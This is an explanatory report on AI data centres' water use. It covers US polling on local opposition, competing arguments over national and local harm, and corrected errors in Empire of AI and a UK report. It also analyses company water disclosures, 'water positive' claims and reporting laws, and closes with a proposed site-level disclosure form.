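In March 2026, Gallup telephoned a random sample of 1,000 American adults and asked whether they favoured "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 48% were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, a total of 71%, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. The margin of error was 4 points.

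The question did not mention water. In April, Gallup ran a separate web survey that asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, but only 18% named water and 18% named energy. Together, the two surveys imply that roughly 13% of Americans oppose a local data centre and name water as a reason. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* reported that people put "equal weight" on water and energy as top concerns. That is accurate, but the phrase does not show that each share was under a fifth of opponents.

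The largest of these surveys, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), covered 8,512 adults in January 2026 and also did not ask about water directly. In it, 39% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4% said mostly good. Among people who had heard a lot about data centres, 63% said mostly bad, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may have persuaded them, or people who already disliked data centres may have followed the news more closely. Views had become more negative by September (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

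McDermott and Sanders of the Associated Press reported that in a 2025 poll, about four in ten Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, more than said the same about meat production or air travel. This ranking is hard to defend for water. Producing a kilogram of beef takes 925 litres, as much as about 690,000 median Gemini prompts, including the water consumed to generate their electricity.

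Other polls put a water claim into the question itself. In May 2023, a survey asked 1,000 people whether they knew that "about 16 oz of water is required to power an average ChatGPT conversation". Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023) reports that 66% did not and 10% did. The pollsters presented a modelled estimate as a fact, and so taught it to most of the people they interviewed.

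The Rainey Center, a policy group that wants more data centres, polled 1,008 registered voters online in February 2026. It found that 55% held "negative or uncertain beliefs" about data centres' water use, a category that includes both critics and people who were unsure. The pollsters then told respondents that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Afterwards, 33% said they were more supportive and 13% said they were less supportive. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) presents this as voters learning the truth. But a data centre that reuses water in a closed loop can still have a cooling tower that evaporates water. The 20-point gap also doesn't measure a rise in support, because someone can be "more supportive" than before and still be opposed.

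### The case that AI's water use is trivial

Andy Masley has become the best-known critic of claims about AI's water use. Masley's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American data centres consumed 200 to 250 million gallons (760 to 950 million litres) of water a day in 2023, directly and indirectly. That is about 0.2% of the fresh water the country consumes, and AI accounted for about a fifth of it.
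2. If direct consumption triples by 2030, it will reach 150 million gallons (570 million litres) a day, or 0.12% of current national consumption.
3. One person's use of AI adds almost nothing to the water that person already consumes through food, goods and electricity.
4. Locally, data centres resemble other industries. Meta's site in Newton County, Georgia, takes about 2% of the county's water, half as much as a pharmaceutical plant there.
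5. Data centres pay far more tax for each gallon they use. In Maricopa County, Arizona, Masley puts the figure at 50 times that of golf courses.
6. Towns should therefore plan for data centres as they would for any factory, and AI's water use does not deserve special alarm.

The first three premises hold up well. If Berkeley's estimate is right, Masley's national figure is too low, because he assumes that indirect use is four times direct use rather than 12 times. Berkeley's totals give about 626 million gallons (2.4 billion litres) a day, which is still only 0.5% of national consumption. The Water Foundation, which supports the campaigns against data centres, cites a projection of 60 to 110 billion gallons of direct consumption a year by 2030. That is up to twice Masley's figure, but still less than 0.25% of national consumption. Shares can be much larger in individual states. According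 to The Information, University of Texas researchers expect data centres' withdrawals to rise from 0.75% of the state's water demand in 2025 to between 3% and 9% by 2040.

The fourth premise is based mainly on annual averages, which do not show whether a utility can meet demand on the hottest day. In some places, such as the Washington area, data centres' share is also well above 2%.

A dry town can sensibly consider tax per gallon, but it is a poor measure of harm. It counts only water used on site, so a dry-cooled data centre would score extremely well however much water the power stations supplying it consumed. It also matters whether the project pays the usual taxes, since many developers choose places that offer them tax breaks. Masley calculates that replacing Arizona's golf courses with data centres using the same amount of water would bring in another $42 billion a year. By his figures,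 golf courses in Maricopa County alone use about 30 times as much water as all the state's data centres. His calculation therefore assumes that Arizona could find customers and electricity for about 30 times as many data centres.

Some people who make the same case as Masley go further. Mahmood (2026), in *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, writes that AI infrastructure has never raised water prices anywhere in America. Masley names one partial exception, Newton County, where the water authority's documents list Meta's second campus among its reasons for speeding up its construction programme, along with other industrial customers and inflation.

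### The case that the harm is local

Local campaigners, and researchers such as Shaolei Ren, start from the place where the water comes from. Their argument can also be set out in steps:

1. A data centre draws on a particular utility and river, so its share of national consumption does not show whether there is enough water.
2. Its demand peaks in hot weather, when other customers also need the most.
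3. Companies often do not disclose the water use of individual sites, so residents cannot check what they are told.
4. If the utility has to build new pipes and treatment works, households may end up paying for them.
5. Communities should therefore get the figures before a project goes ahead, and have the power to delay or refuse it.

The evidence on spare capacity and peak demand supports the first two premises. Masanet confirms the third, at least for many large operators. The fourth is less certain. Masley argues that most American utilities set rates for industry and households separately, and that developers often pay for the upgrades they need. The Newton County case suggests that these protections are incomplete, but one county where several things were pushing up costs is weak evidence of a general problem. The lack of disclosure makes it hard to show either that harm occurred or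 that it didn't.

Much of the disagreement arises because people are using water figures to make different decisions. Masley's figures help someone decide whether to use a chatbot or judge whether AI threatens the country's water, but they are much less useful to a council considering a planning application. Masley accepts that individual sites can strain a local water system, and campaigners do not need to show that AI uses a lot of water nationally. Peter Gleick, a co-founder of the Pacific Institute, told Axios that the important question is how much water a data centre uses in the region that supplies it.

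They do disagree about who should decide. Masley wants ecologists, economists and city officials to settle these questions, "not everyday voters shouting down local meetings with misleading statistics". But residents will struggle to find better statistics if the developer has not published any.

### Whether water stands in for other objections

Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, told Axios that worries about water are largely a "substitute" for worries about a fast-growing industry. She added that national totals can hide local effects.

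Some survey evidence fits this. In a University of Houston survey, water was the third most common reason for opposing a data centre within a mile of home, yet 66% of respondents were not concerned about their own access to water. However, people may care about their neighbours or the river, or object to a company taking a lot of drinking water even if they expect to have enough themselves.

Water seems to be one of several real concerns people have about data centres, rather than mainly a polite way to object to AI. If it were mainly that, people's opinion of AI should predict their opinion of data centres, but Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reports that beliefs about AI and political affiliation made little difference. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, "water" and "power" were by far the most common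 words opponents used, among both Republicans and Democrats. Water may get more attention than the other concerns because a number of litres is easy to repeat.

### A thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

The best-known mistake about AI's water use appeared in Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI*. Hao described a data centre that Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Google's filing said the site could take in 169 litres (45 gallons) of drinking water a second. Over a year, that is

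169 × 31,536,000 = 5.33 billion litres (1.4 billion gallons).

Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, which she understood to be the residents' annual use, and wrote that the data centre could use over a thousand times as much water as they did.

In November 2025, Masley pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the figure for Cerrillos, read as litres, left each resident with less than 0.2 litres a day, too little to drink. The local water company's records showed 54.1 million cubic metres for its whole system, and Cerrillos accounted for about a tenth of that. Masley concluded that the figure for Cerrillos was in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

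Hao replied to Masley in the comments that the number came from a freedom-of-information request to the water company. It had seemed strange to her too, and her Chilean collaborator had asked the company whether the units were wrong, but got no reply. She used the number because other journalists and organisations who had followed the story supported it, but nobody seems to have done the single division that would have settled whether it was right.

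Her collaborator then confirmed the error, and Hao (2025) published a correction in December. The residents had used 5.10 billion litres (1.3 billion gallons), so the ratio was 1.045 instead of 1,045. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

Masley welcomed the correction but still disagrees with Hao about the 169 litres. This was the most Google would be allowed to take, and Masley expects normal use to be far lower. Google's site at The Dalles, Oregon, had the same maximum and took about a fifth of it. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how much to reduce a maximum when estimating actual use, and that companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for instance, sought a 48% increase for three data centres in Aragon, Spain.

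The table shows how much the comparison depends on these choices. All the figures are for intake. The second row uses Masley's rounded estimate of a million gallons a day.

| Data centre's yearly intake | Compared with homes in Cerrillos | Compared with the whole water system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum all year: 5.33 billion litres | 105% | 9.8% |
| Masley's estimate: 1.39 billion litres | 27% | 2.6% |

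(Masley's post gives 22% and 3%. The differences come from rounding and from a slip that turns 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion a year.)

The maximum matters to the waterworks, but it is a poor basis for an annual total because the total would then count every hour of the year at the peak rate. The word "could" makes Hao's corrected sentence defensible, but many readers will take it as a forecast. Masley's discount, however, comes from a single site in another country. Giving both rows would have been fairer than giving only one.

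Hao also corrected a second passage that said AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. That range is Li and colleagues' estimate for withdrawal, which is about 11 times their estimate for consumption. Masley was right about that error, but made a similar one in the same post. To show that little of the water would be drinkable, he used a forecast of direct consumption by all American data centres in 2028 as if it covered AI worldwide. His answer of about 3% is still close to the share of withdrawals that are direct in Li and colleagues' estimate.

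The thousandfold error probably had no effect on the dispute in Chile. A local group, MOSACAT, had found the correct figure, 169 litres a second, in Google's 347-page filing and objected to the amount years before the book came out.

### England's missing five billion litres

The British example began with a report from the Government Digital Sustainability Alliance, which advises on the environmental effects of government computing. In the report, *Water use in AI and Data Centres*, Kenny writes that the UK "already faces" a projected deficit of nearly 5 billion litres (1.3 billion gallons) of water a day by 2050, and argues that AI will make this worse. The Alliance's name makes the report sound like official policy, but *AI's thirst for water*, a post on the government's website by Kis, Lunj and Kenny (2025), says that the views are the authors' own. All three work for private companies.

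Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, an article for Computer Weekly, traced the number to the shortfall of 4,947.7 million litres a day that England's public water supply would face if water companies did nothing. Once the companies' planned measures are included, the same dataset shows a surplus of 895 million litres (236 million gallons) a day. The Guardian's *AI boom means regulator cannot predict future water shortages in England* (2025) had already stated this condition, reporting that the shortage would come "without urgent action".

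The planned surplus may not materialise, and Kenny reasonably objects that the plans leave out data centres. But current estimates of their demand are small compared with either number. Water UK, the industry's trade body, puts data centres' average use at 6.6 million litres (1.7 million gallons) a day, rising to 19.8 million if capacity triples by 2030. The increase would use about 1.5% of the surplus, and even Water UK's worst case for peak demand, 77 million litres a day, is less than a tenth of it. Demand could keep growing after 2030, and a national surplus does not help a town whose local network has no spare capacity. Thames Water found that its existing network could not meet the needs of Amazon's planned site in Didcot.

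Kenny's report has other problems of the same kind. One table gives England's water supply as 14,000 billion litres a day when it should be 14 billion, another error by a factor of a thousand. The report also compares Li and colleagues' withdrawal figure with the UK's "consumption". And it says a 100-megawatt data centre can consume 2.5 billion litres (660 million gallons) a year. That is 6.8 million litres a day, so one such site would use more than Water UK estimates for all the country's data centres.

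Adshead blames the industry's secrecy as well as the report. Of the ten largest data centres in the British planning system, only one, the one-gigawatt Elsham Tech Park, had published any information about water with its application. Its developer expects it to take in 14.4 million litres (3.8 million gallons) a year with dry cooling, and says evaporative cooling would have needed about 2 billion litres.

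Reassuring British figures need checking too. The trade association techUK stressed that 64% of the data centres it surveyed used 10 million litres (2.6 million gallons) of water a year or less, according to The Ecologist's *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand*. The campaign group Foxglove objected that the survey was anonymous and self-reported, according to Computer Weekly's *TechUK report on datacentre water usage habits criticised*. Even if every answer was honest, the typical site's water use is a poor guide to the total. A separate study covered by H2O Global News found that six facilities accounted for 65% of the water used by England's data centres.

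Newspapers also mix up peak and average demand. In September 2026 the Times reported that data centres' water demand would rise from 14 million to 42 million litres a day. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that these were Water UK's figures for peak demand, more than twice the averages.

### The dry wells near Meta's site in Georgia

As proof that AI drains local water, people often cite a New York Times headline about taps that ran dry near Meta's data centre in Newton County. According to Masley, the article itself attributes the problem to sediment that construction stirred up in the groundwater. The data centre had not yet started operating, and it does not draw on local groundwater.

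If that explanation is right, the site's water use did not cause the damage. A completely dry-cooled data centre could have harmed the same wells, and a low WUE would not have protected the neighbours. They would have needed a survey of nearby wells before building started, sediment controls, and somebody obliged to pay for repairs. Masley says Meta wronged the residents and owes them compensation.

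He also says that the case has nothing to do with AI, because any large building could have had the same effect. He is right about the mechanism, but a family deciding whether to oppose a data centre next door will reasonably count the construction as part of the project. The wells are good evidence about the risks of construction, but they don't show how much water a data centre needs for cooling.

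### Cancelled projects and changed designs

Local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed American data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Water Foundation. The cancelled projects represented more than $41.7 billion of investment. Over 100 new campaigns started in the same three months. By early 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills to temporarily ban new data centres, and dozens of cities and counties had passed such bans.

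The totals do not separate opposition over water from opposition for other reasons, so they cannot show how much the water figures contributed. The Water Foundation itself lists electricity demand, noise, light, land, tax breaks and dislike of AI among the campaigners' reasons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local meetings opposed new projects. That is well above Gallup's 71%, probably because people who object are more likely to attend. A better test of water's influence would compare similar projects with different water needs, or measure whether opposition falls when a developer switches to dry cooling.

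A moratorium on data centres is weak evidence that water mattered, because it also stops dry-cooled projects. Restrictions on cooling methods are much more specific evidence. Axios reports that Virginia's lawmakers have moved towards limiting the most water-intensive methods. Aaron Bilyeu of the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure told Axios that, in "the court of public opinion", consuming water for cooling is no longer acceptable. Google's switch to air cooling in Uruguay, after a drought and protests, also suggests that concern about water affects how data centres are cooled.

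There is stronger evidence that arguments about water have changed how companies cool data centres than that they have stopped companies from building them. Public pressure is not the only possible cause of the change, because newer AI chips tolerate warmer liquid, which makes dry cooling cheaper. The change may not give residents everything they wanted, since dry cooling usually needs more electricity, and in Pew's survey almost as many people worried about home energy costs as about the environment.

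## What AI companies disclose now

Companies have also responded to public pressure by publishing more about their water use. In June 2026 Amazon disclosed for the first time how much water its data centres withdrew, reporting 9.4 billion litres (2.5 billion gallons) for 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft had published totals since at least 2020, according to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*. In July Microsoft added figures for individual locations. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage*, attributes this to concern in nearby communities.

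### Four companies' reports

The table below draws mainly on Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, which covers its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and on Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*. Google's water consumption comes from Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), and Microsoft's WUE comes from Quartz (2026). Google's WUE is the rate that Elsworth and colleagues used for its AI data centres.

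| | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | 2025 | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Withdrawal | 9.4 billion litres, data centres only | Published by municipality | Published by municipality | 13.3 billion litres, including offices |
| Consumption | Not in its AWS summary | 41.3 billion litres | Less than a twentieth of its indirect consumption | 8.2 billion litres, including offices |
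| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.12, by withdrawal | 1.15, by consumption (AI data centres, 2024) | About 0.2 or less (inferred) | 0.27, probably by consumption |
| Figures by place | Some regions, such as Ohio | Every municipality | Every municipality | 29 locations, owned sites only |
| Indirect water | Tracked but not published | Not published | Published | Not published |

In gallons, Google consumed 10.9 billion, while Microsoft withdrew 3.5 billion and consumed 2.2 billion.

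These totals count different things, but a company cannot consume more water than it withdraws, so Google must have withdrawn at least four times as much as Amazon's data centres. Differences in cooling probably explain much of the gap. Amazon's data centres mostly blow outdoor air past the servers, and Amazon says they evaporate water only when it is hotter than about 85 °F (29 °C) outside. Google's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025 and its electricity use by 37%, so it consumed almost as much water per kilowatt-hour as the year before.

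The companies also define water consumption differently. Microsoft defines it as withdrawal minus discharge. Meta's *Our approach to water restoration* defines it as water that does not return to its *original* source. Meta's wording, read literally, is close to the wider definition that Grubert and colleagues take from ISO 14046.

Amazon calculates WUE from water withdrawal, while Microsoft appears to use consumption. Microsoft used 37 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, about 32 billion of it for computing, given its PUE of 1.17. Multiplying that by its WUE of 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour gives 8.5 billion litres, which is close to its water consumption and far below its withdrawal. Amazon's WUE of 0.12 would be lower if it were also based on consumption.

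Amazon says its data centres are over seven times as water-efficient as the industry average, which it puts at 0.84 litres per kilowatt-hour. That average is based on the International Energy Agency's world totals, and Amazon's *Water stewardship* says the company derived it from a consumption figure. Amazon would be only three times as efficient as Berkeley's American average of 0.36, or somewhat more if both figures measured consumption. Amazon very probably uses less water per kilowatt-hour than most operators, but the size of its lead depends on the benchmark.

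Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for AWS in the Americas, told Latitude Media that efficiency is the best metric and that total volumes are "just big numbers". He has a point, because a high total can mean that a company is large rather than wasteful. But although Amazon's WUE (water used per unit of computing electricity) fell by 52% between 2021 and 2025, its total water use still grew if its computing electricity more than doubled. Amazon has not published the earlier totals needed to check this. It says only that water withdrawal at the sites it owns and operates fell by 2% from 2024 to 2025.

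### Missing meters and leased buildings

Microsoft estimates much of the water use it reports. Utility bills record withdrawal at its largest sites, but most sites have no meter for discharge. The company assumes that offices without irrigation consume 10% of the water they withdraw. At data centres without meters, it estimates both withdrawal and consumption from water usage effectiveness (WUE). The close match between its WUE and its consumption is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right.

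The 29 sites in Microsoft's table of locations withdrew 4.7 billion litres (1.2 billion gallons) of water, or 36% of the company's total. Leased data centres, offices, laboratories and some small sites account for the rest, but the table does not include them.

Microsoft's average WUE would be a poor guide to the sites it owns in Phoenix, Dublin or Quincy, Washington. The Phoenix sites withdrew 981 million litres (259 million gallons), about 1.03 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity used. Those in Dublin used more electricity but withdrew only 18 million litres (4.8 million gallons), about a 75th as much per kilowatt-hour. Quincy had the largest withdrawal of the company's owned locations, at 1.3 billion litres (341 million gallons), but 74% of that was not drinking water.

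Outside auditors check only part of what companies disclose. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's total water withdrawal, discharge and consumption, and found no need for material changes. Its review was limited, which gives much less assurance than a full examination, and did not cover the table of locations. Amazon has an auditor verify withdrawal at every site each year, but residents cannot see most of the site figures.

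AI companies publish forecasts of their water use less often than past totals. According to The Star's *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026), Microsoft expects to use about 18 billion litres (4.8 billion gallons) in 2030, but this forecast excludes more than $50 billion of data-centre deals it signed in 2025. Within a year, Microsoft lowered its 2030 estimate for the Jakarta area from 1.9 billion litres (502 million gallons) to 664 million litres (175 million gallons). The reduction may reflect better cooling or a change of plan, but either way a town should not rely heavily on such a forecast.

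Google and Meta report water withdrawal for every municipality where they operate, but only after a data centre has opened, which is too late to inform the local council's decision on whether to approve it.

### Only Meta publishes indirect water

Meta is the only one of the four to publish its indirect water consumption. In 2024 it was more than 20 times the company's direct consumption, as Latitude Media reports, and it had grown every year since 2021. The ratio is plausible. Meta's indirect consumption in 2023 averaged 3.62 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a twentieth of that is 0.18 litres, which is reasonable for efficient data centres. (This is also the basis for Meta's WUE in the table.)

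Microsoft publishes its electricity use, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much water is consumed in generating that electricity. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, ITIF's figure without hydropower, generating Microsoft's 37 billion kilowatt-hours would consume 67 billion litres (18 billion gallons). At Berkeley's 4.52 litres, it would consume 167 billion litres (44 billion gallons). These estimates are 8 and 20 times the water consumption Microsoft reports, though both rates are for the United States and Microsoft operates worldwide.

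Amazon told Latitude Media that it tracks its indirect water use but has not published the figure because the industry has no common reporting standard. It said that results vary widely with the assumptions and that it is working with experts on a consistent method. The disagreements over hydropower show that this difficulty is real. But Meta publishes a figure without a common standard, and Amazon could do the same if it stated its assumptions.

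Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, said that the company reports its direct water use because it has operational control over it, and that it reduces its indirect use by buying carbon-free energy. Because Google doesn't publish a figure for indirect use, nobody outside the company can tell how much water these purchases save. Microsoft called indirect water use an emerging area of focus. Neither company said whether it tracks its indirect use.

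### When an AI lab rents its computers

Many AI models run in data centres that their developers don't own. The data centre's owner receives the water bill, the cloud company knows which customers used the servers, and the AI lab knows which models it ran. Calculating a model's water use requires information from all three.

The labs have published little to fill this gap. Neither OpenAI's per-query figure nor Mistral's study of one model names any data centres. American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe risks that matter to investors, which could include a water shortage, but it does not specifically require them to report how much water they use.

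Amazon has closed part of the gap for its own customers, among whom it names Anthropic and OpenAI. Since 16 July 2026, customers have been able to look up their estimated share of its withdrawal by account, service and region, according to TechInformed's *AWS gives cloud customers annual water withdrawal estimates*. Amazon's *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026) illustrates the calculation with a group of data centres that withdraws 500 cubic metres (132,000 gallons) a year:

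1. One type of server rack accounts for 60% of the group's planned power draw, so Amazon assigns it 300 cubic metres.
2. One cloud service accounts for 25% of the use of those racks, so it gets 75.
3. One customer accounts for half the use of that service, so it gets 37.5 cubic metres (9,900 gallons).

The result is an annual withdrawal figure that does not show when the customer used the water. Suppose a region withdraws nearly all its water in summer, and two labs each do a tenth of the year's computing there, one in January and the other in July. Amazon would assign each a tenth of the water, although the first lab's work needed almost none. Amazon acknowledges that the method does not capture seasonal differences. The method also ignores differences between buildings in a region because, Amazon reasons, customers do not choose which building they are in. That is fair to customers, but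 it makes the figure less useful to someone who lives near one of the buildings.

The estimates are also private unless the customer publishes them. A lab that published them would still have to divide its share of the water among its models and add the water used by any other cloud providers it had.

Apex's *Independent Assurance Statement* supports Amazon's method for dividing its water use among customers, but Apex did not check the total being divided. That total includes water used in buildings that Amazon shares and other companies operate. If those companies publish their own figures, the same litre may be reported twice.

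### What "water positive" means

All four companies have promised to become "water positive", meaning that they will replenish more water than they use. Replenishment means paying for projects that restore or save water, such as repairing city pipes, improving irrigation or restoring wetlands. Microsoft says it has reached this goal worldwide, five years early. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) reports that the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion litres) in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed, against a goal of 120%.

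These percentages are hard to compare because the companies measure replenishment against different amounts. Microsoft compares replenishment with the water it withdraws, and Google with the fresh water it consumes. Meta aims to restore 200% of the water it consumes in regions of high water stress and 100% in regions of medium stress. If Microsoft replenished 8.2 billion litres, that would be 100% of the water it consumes but 62% of the water it withdraws.

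Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) gives a formula:

water positive % = (water reused by others + replenishment) ÷ (withdrawal − reclaimed water and rainwater) × 100.

Amazon says that it had reached 75% by the end of 2025, but the amounts in its own summary give a different answer. They put replenishment at 9.4 billion litres, the same as withdrawal, and the reclaimed water used for cooling at 0.85 billion. Even without counting any water that others reused, the result is

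9.4 ÷ (9.4 − 0.85) × 100 = 110%.

Amazon may have left out some projects, such as those that count towards a separate pledge for its operations in India, when it calculated the 75%. Or one of the published amounts may be wrong.

All these percentages leave out most of the water that power stations consume. If Meta restored twice its direct consumption everywhere, and its indirect consumption were still 20 times its direct consumption, it would replenish less than a tenth of the two combined.

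### How companies estimate replenished water

Amazon has an outside expert estimate the volume of water before it funds a project. Afterwards it meters the water where it can, for example in a pipe. For most projects that restore natural land, it has to use a model updated each year with actual rainfall. For other projects, such as connecting homes to a water supply, it relies on assumptions it describes as conservative. It also requires that a project would not have happened without its money, a condition that is essential but hard to prove.

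Water replenishment is often impossible to meter. For example, Amazon (2026) is paying to clear invasive plants from 16,000 acres (6,500 hectares) of woodland near Atlanta, Georgia, so that the vegetation takes up less water and more reaches the rivers. It expects this to replenish 370 million gallons (1.4 billion litres) a year. Nobody can meter water that plants did not take up, so the estimate depends on a model of how much the cleared plants would have used.

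Some replenishment projects add no water. In Ohio, Amazon is restoring wetlands and grassland to filter more than 72 million gallons (273 million litres) of river water a year. Its Ohio projects, apparently including this one, will replenish 97 million gallons a year, slightly more than the 93 million its data centres there withdrew in 2025. Cleaner water is a benefit, but if this project is included, most of the 97 million gallons was already flowing to the river.

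The difference between withdrawal and consumption also matters for irrigation savings. In Aragón, Spain, Amazon is helping to replace 25 kilometres of open ditches with pipes, which it expects to save more than 10 billion litres (2.6 billion gallons) a year. Some of the water now lost from the ditches evaporates, and saving that leaves more for everyone. But some of it seeps into the ground and may reach an aquifer or river that other people use. Stopping this seepage helps the farmers but can leave less water for people who relied on it.

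The Aragón project will cost €3.73 million and is expected to save more water each year than the 9.4 billion litres that all Amazon's data centres withdrew in 2025. A company that only wanted to meet a worldwide target could therefore do so quite cheaply by funding irrigation projects wherever they save the most water.

### Why the basin matters

A litre saved in Spain does nothing for a river in Virginia, because the two basins are not connected. Even within a basin, a project downstream of a data centre may not help the town whose wells supply it, and water saved in winter is of little use in July unless someone can store it. (One of Amazon's projects, in Hermiston, Oregon, does exactly that, by pumping winter water from the Columbia River into an aquifer.)

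Microsoft's table of locations lets readers check how well replenishment matches withdrawal. These are some of its figures, in millions of litres. Withdrawal covers only sites Microsoft owns.

| Location | Withdrawal | Replenishment |
|---|---|---|
| Quincy, Washington | 1,292 | 833 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 981 | 2,675 |
| Singapore | 423 | 0 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 362 | 0 |
| Querétaro, Mexico | 19 | 1,119 |
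| Madrid, Spain | 15 | 515 |
| All 29 locations | 4,717 | 6,247 |

In total, Microsoft replenished 132% of the water these sites withdrew, but only seven of the 29 locations had any replenishment. If a surplus in one location cannot offset a shortfall in another, the share falls to 52%. That figure may be slightly too low, since some of the surplus in places like Phoenix may cover leased data centres nearby. It may also be too high, because a project in the same city as a data centre may be in a different river basin and not replenish the source the data centre draws on.

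Microsoft's worldwide claim also depends on replenishment that isn't in the table. The company withdrew 13.3 billion litres in all, so if the claim covers the same year, it must have replenished at least 7 billion litres (1.9 billion gallons) elsewhere.

Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, said the company's larger aim is to replenish water in the watersheds it withdraws from, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). She said the worldwide milestone proves that the company can deliver projects at scale. Microsoft also argues that some places don't need replenishment, which is reasonable for a wet region. It expects 11 more of the 29 locations to have some replenishment by 2030.

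Besides its worldwide goal, Amazon has the stricter aim of being water positive in every water-scarce basin where AWS withdraws more than 25 million gallons (95 million litres) a year. It prefers projects in the same small river basin as the data centre, but accepts projects in a larger surrounding basin if nothing closer is reasonably available. If Amazon published its results for each of these basins, they would be much more informative than the 75% figure.

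Even poorly matched replenishment can do a lot of good. A city that loses a fifth of its water through leaks may gain more from a company's repairs than it loses to the company's data centre. But the benefit is local, so a worldwide replenishment percentage gives people elsewhere no reason to think their own water is being replaced.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest reporting rules. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report to an EU database every year. They must report their total water intake and how much of it was drinking water, but not their consumption or peak demand. The regulation that set up the database keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential, so the public sees only totals and averages for countries and for the EU. These could improve national estimates, but residents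 cannot use them to find out how much water a nearby data centre takes in.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model used, or estimate it, but not how much water. They have to give regulators this documentation on request but do not have to publish it. Open-source developers are mostly exempt.

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 93, which would have required data center operators to give their water supplier an estimate of expected use before opening and to report their actual use each year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In May 2026 legislators were considering two more bills on water disclosure and planning, AB 2619 and AB 2469, according to *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much* (Becker, 2026). Becker reports that a patchwork of state, federal and local policies still allows operators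 to keep their actual water use from the public.

US federal law requires more water reporting from power stations than from data centres. Large thermal plants report their cooling water to the Energy Information Administration, which publishes monthly withdrawal and consumption figures for individual plants. Analysts can therefore sometimes find better public data on the water used to generate a data centre's electricity than on the water the data centre itself evaporates.

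Where the law does not require publication, a developer can ask a city or utility to sign a confidentiality agreement, or argue that its water use is a trade secret. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop the newspaper *The Oregonian* from obtaining the water records of Google's data centres. Google argued that the figures could reveal how it cools its servers. The city gave up after about a year and released the records, which showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. Google now publishes the figure for The Dalles every year, which suggests that secrecy was not essential to its business.

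## What an honest water disclosure would contain

Publishing more figures helps only if they answer the questions people have. Those questions differ, so no single number will do.

| Who is asking | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility | How large to build its pipes and treatment works | Intake on the highest day |
| Basin authority | How much water to allocate in a dry season | Consumption by source and month |
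| Town council | Whether to approve a site | Both of these, forecast for the site at full size |
| Investor | Whether a drought could interrupt the power supply | Location and cooling of the power stations |
| User | Which model to choose for a task | An average per task, with its boundary stated |

WUE is not in the table. Cooley and Shimabuku consider it useful for improving a data centre's efficiency but insufficient for judging the centre's effect on local water systems. An investor would not learn much from annual consumption either, which does not reflect constraints such as limits on discharge temperature. ITIF recounts that during the 2007 drought, Duke Energy cut generation at two coal-fired stations in North Carolina because their discharge was hotter than their permits allowed.

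### Fields for each site

An operator should publish the following for every site:

- **Intake**, by month and source (surface water, groundwater, city drinking water or reclaimed water). If a city supplies the water, the operator should name the river or aquifer it comes from.
- **Discharge**, by month, with its destination and what it contains.
- **Consumption**, by month.
- **Peak-day intake**, in litres, and the most the utility has agreed to supply.
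- **Cooling design**, including the device that releases heat outdoors and the temperature at which it starts to evaporate water.
- **WUE and PUE**, each with its category.
- **One-off uses**, such as construction and the first filling of the cooling loops, which WUE leaves out.
- **Method**, meaning whether each figure comes from a meter or an estimate.

A developer seeking approval should fill in the same form with forecasts for the finished site. ITIF proposes that developers also name a backup water source at this stage.

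The cooling field in a disclosure has to name the outdoor device, because "liquid" and "air" describe only how heat leaves the chips. A liquid-cooled site can have a cooling tower on its roof, which evaporates water, and an air-cooled site can have dry coolers, which don't. The AI Now Institute overlooks this in its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), where it advises American cities that liquid cooling uses little or no water and air cooling uses a lot.

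The PUE should preferably be Category 3, which is measured where power enters the computers, because according to Masanet only that category exactly fits the equation for indirect water. Peak water use should be measured at the utility's meter, because some sites store water or chilled water in tanks and draw on it in hot weather. The utility may then have to supply less than the site uses that day.

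### Water at the power stations

The operator should report two figures for indirect consumption, one based on the site's location and one based on its power contracts. ITIF also recommends that regulators ask whether the renewable power a developer claims can physically reach the site. For investors, the operator should add indirect withdrawal and list the main power stations supplying the site, with each station's cooling system and local water stress.

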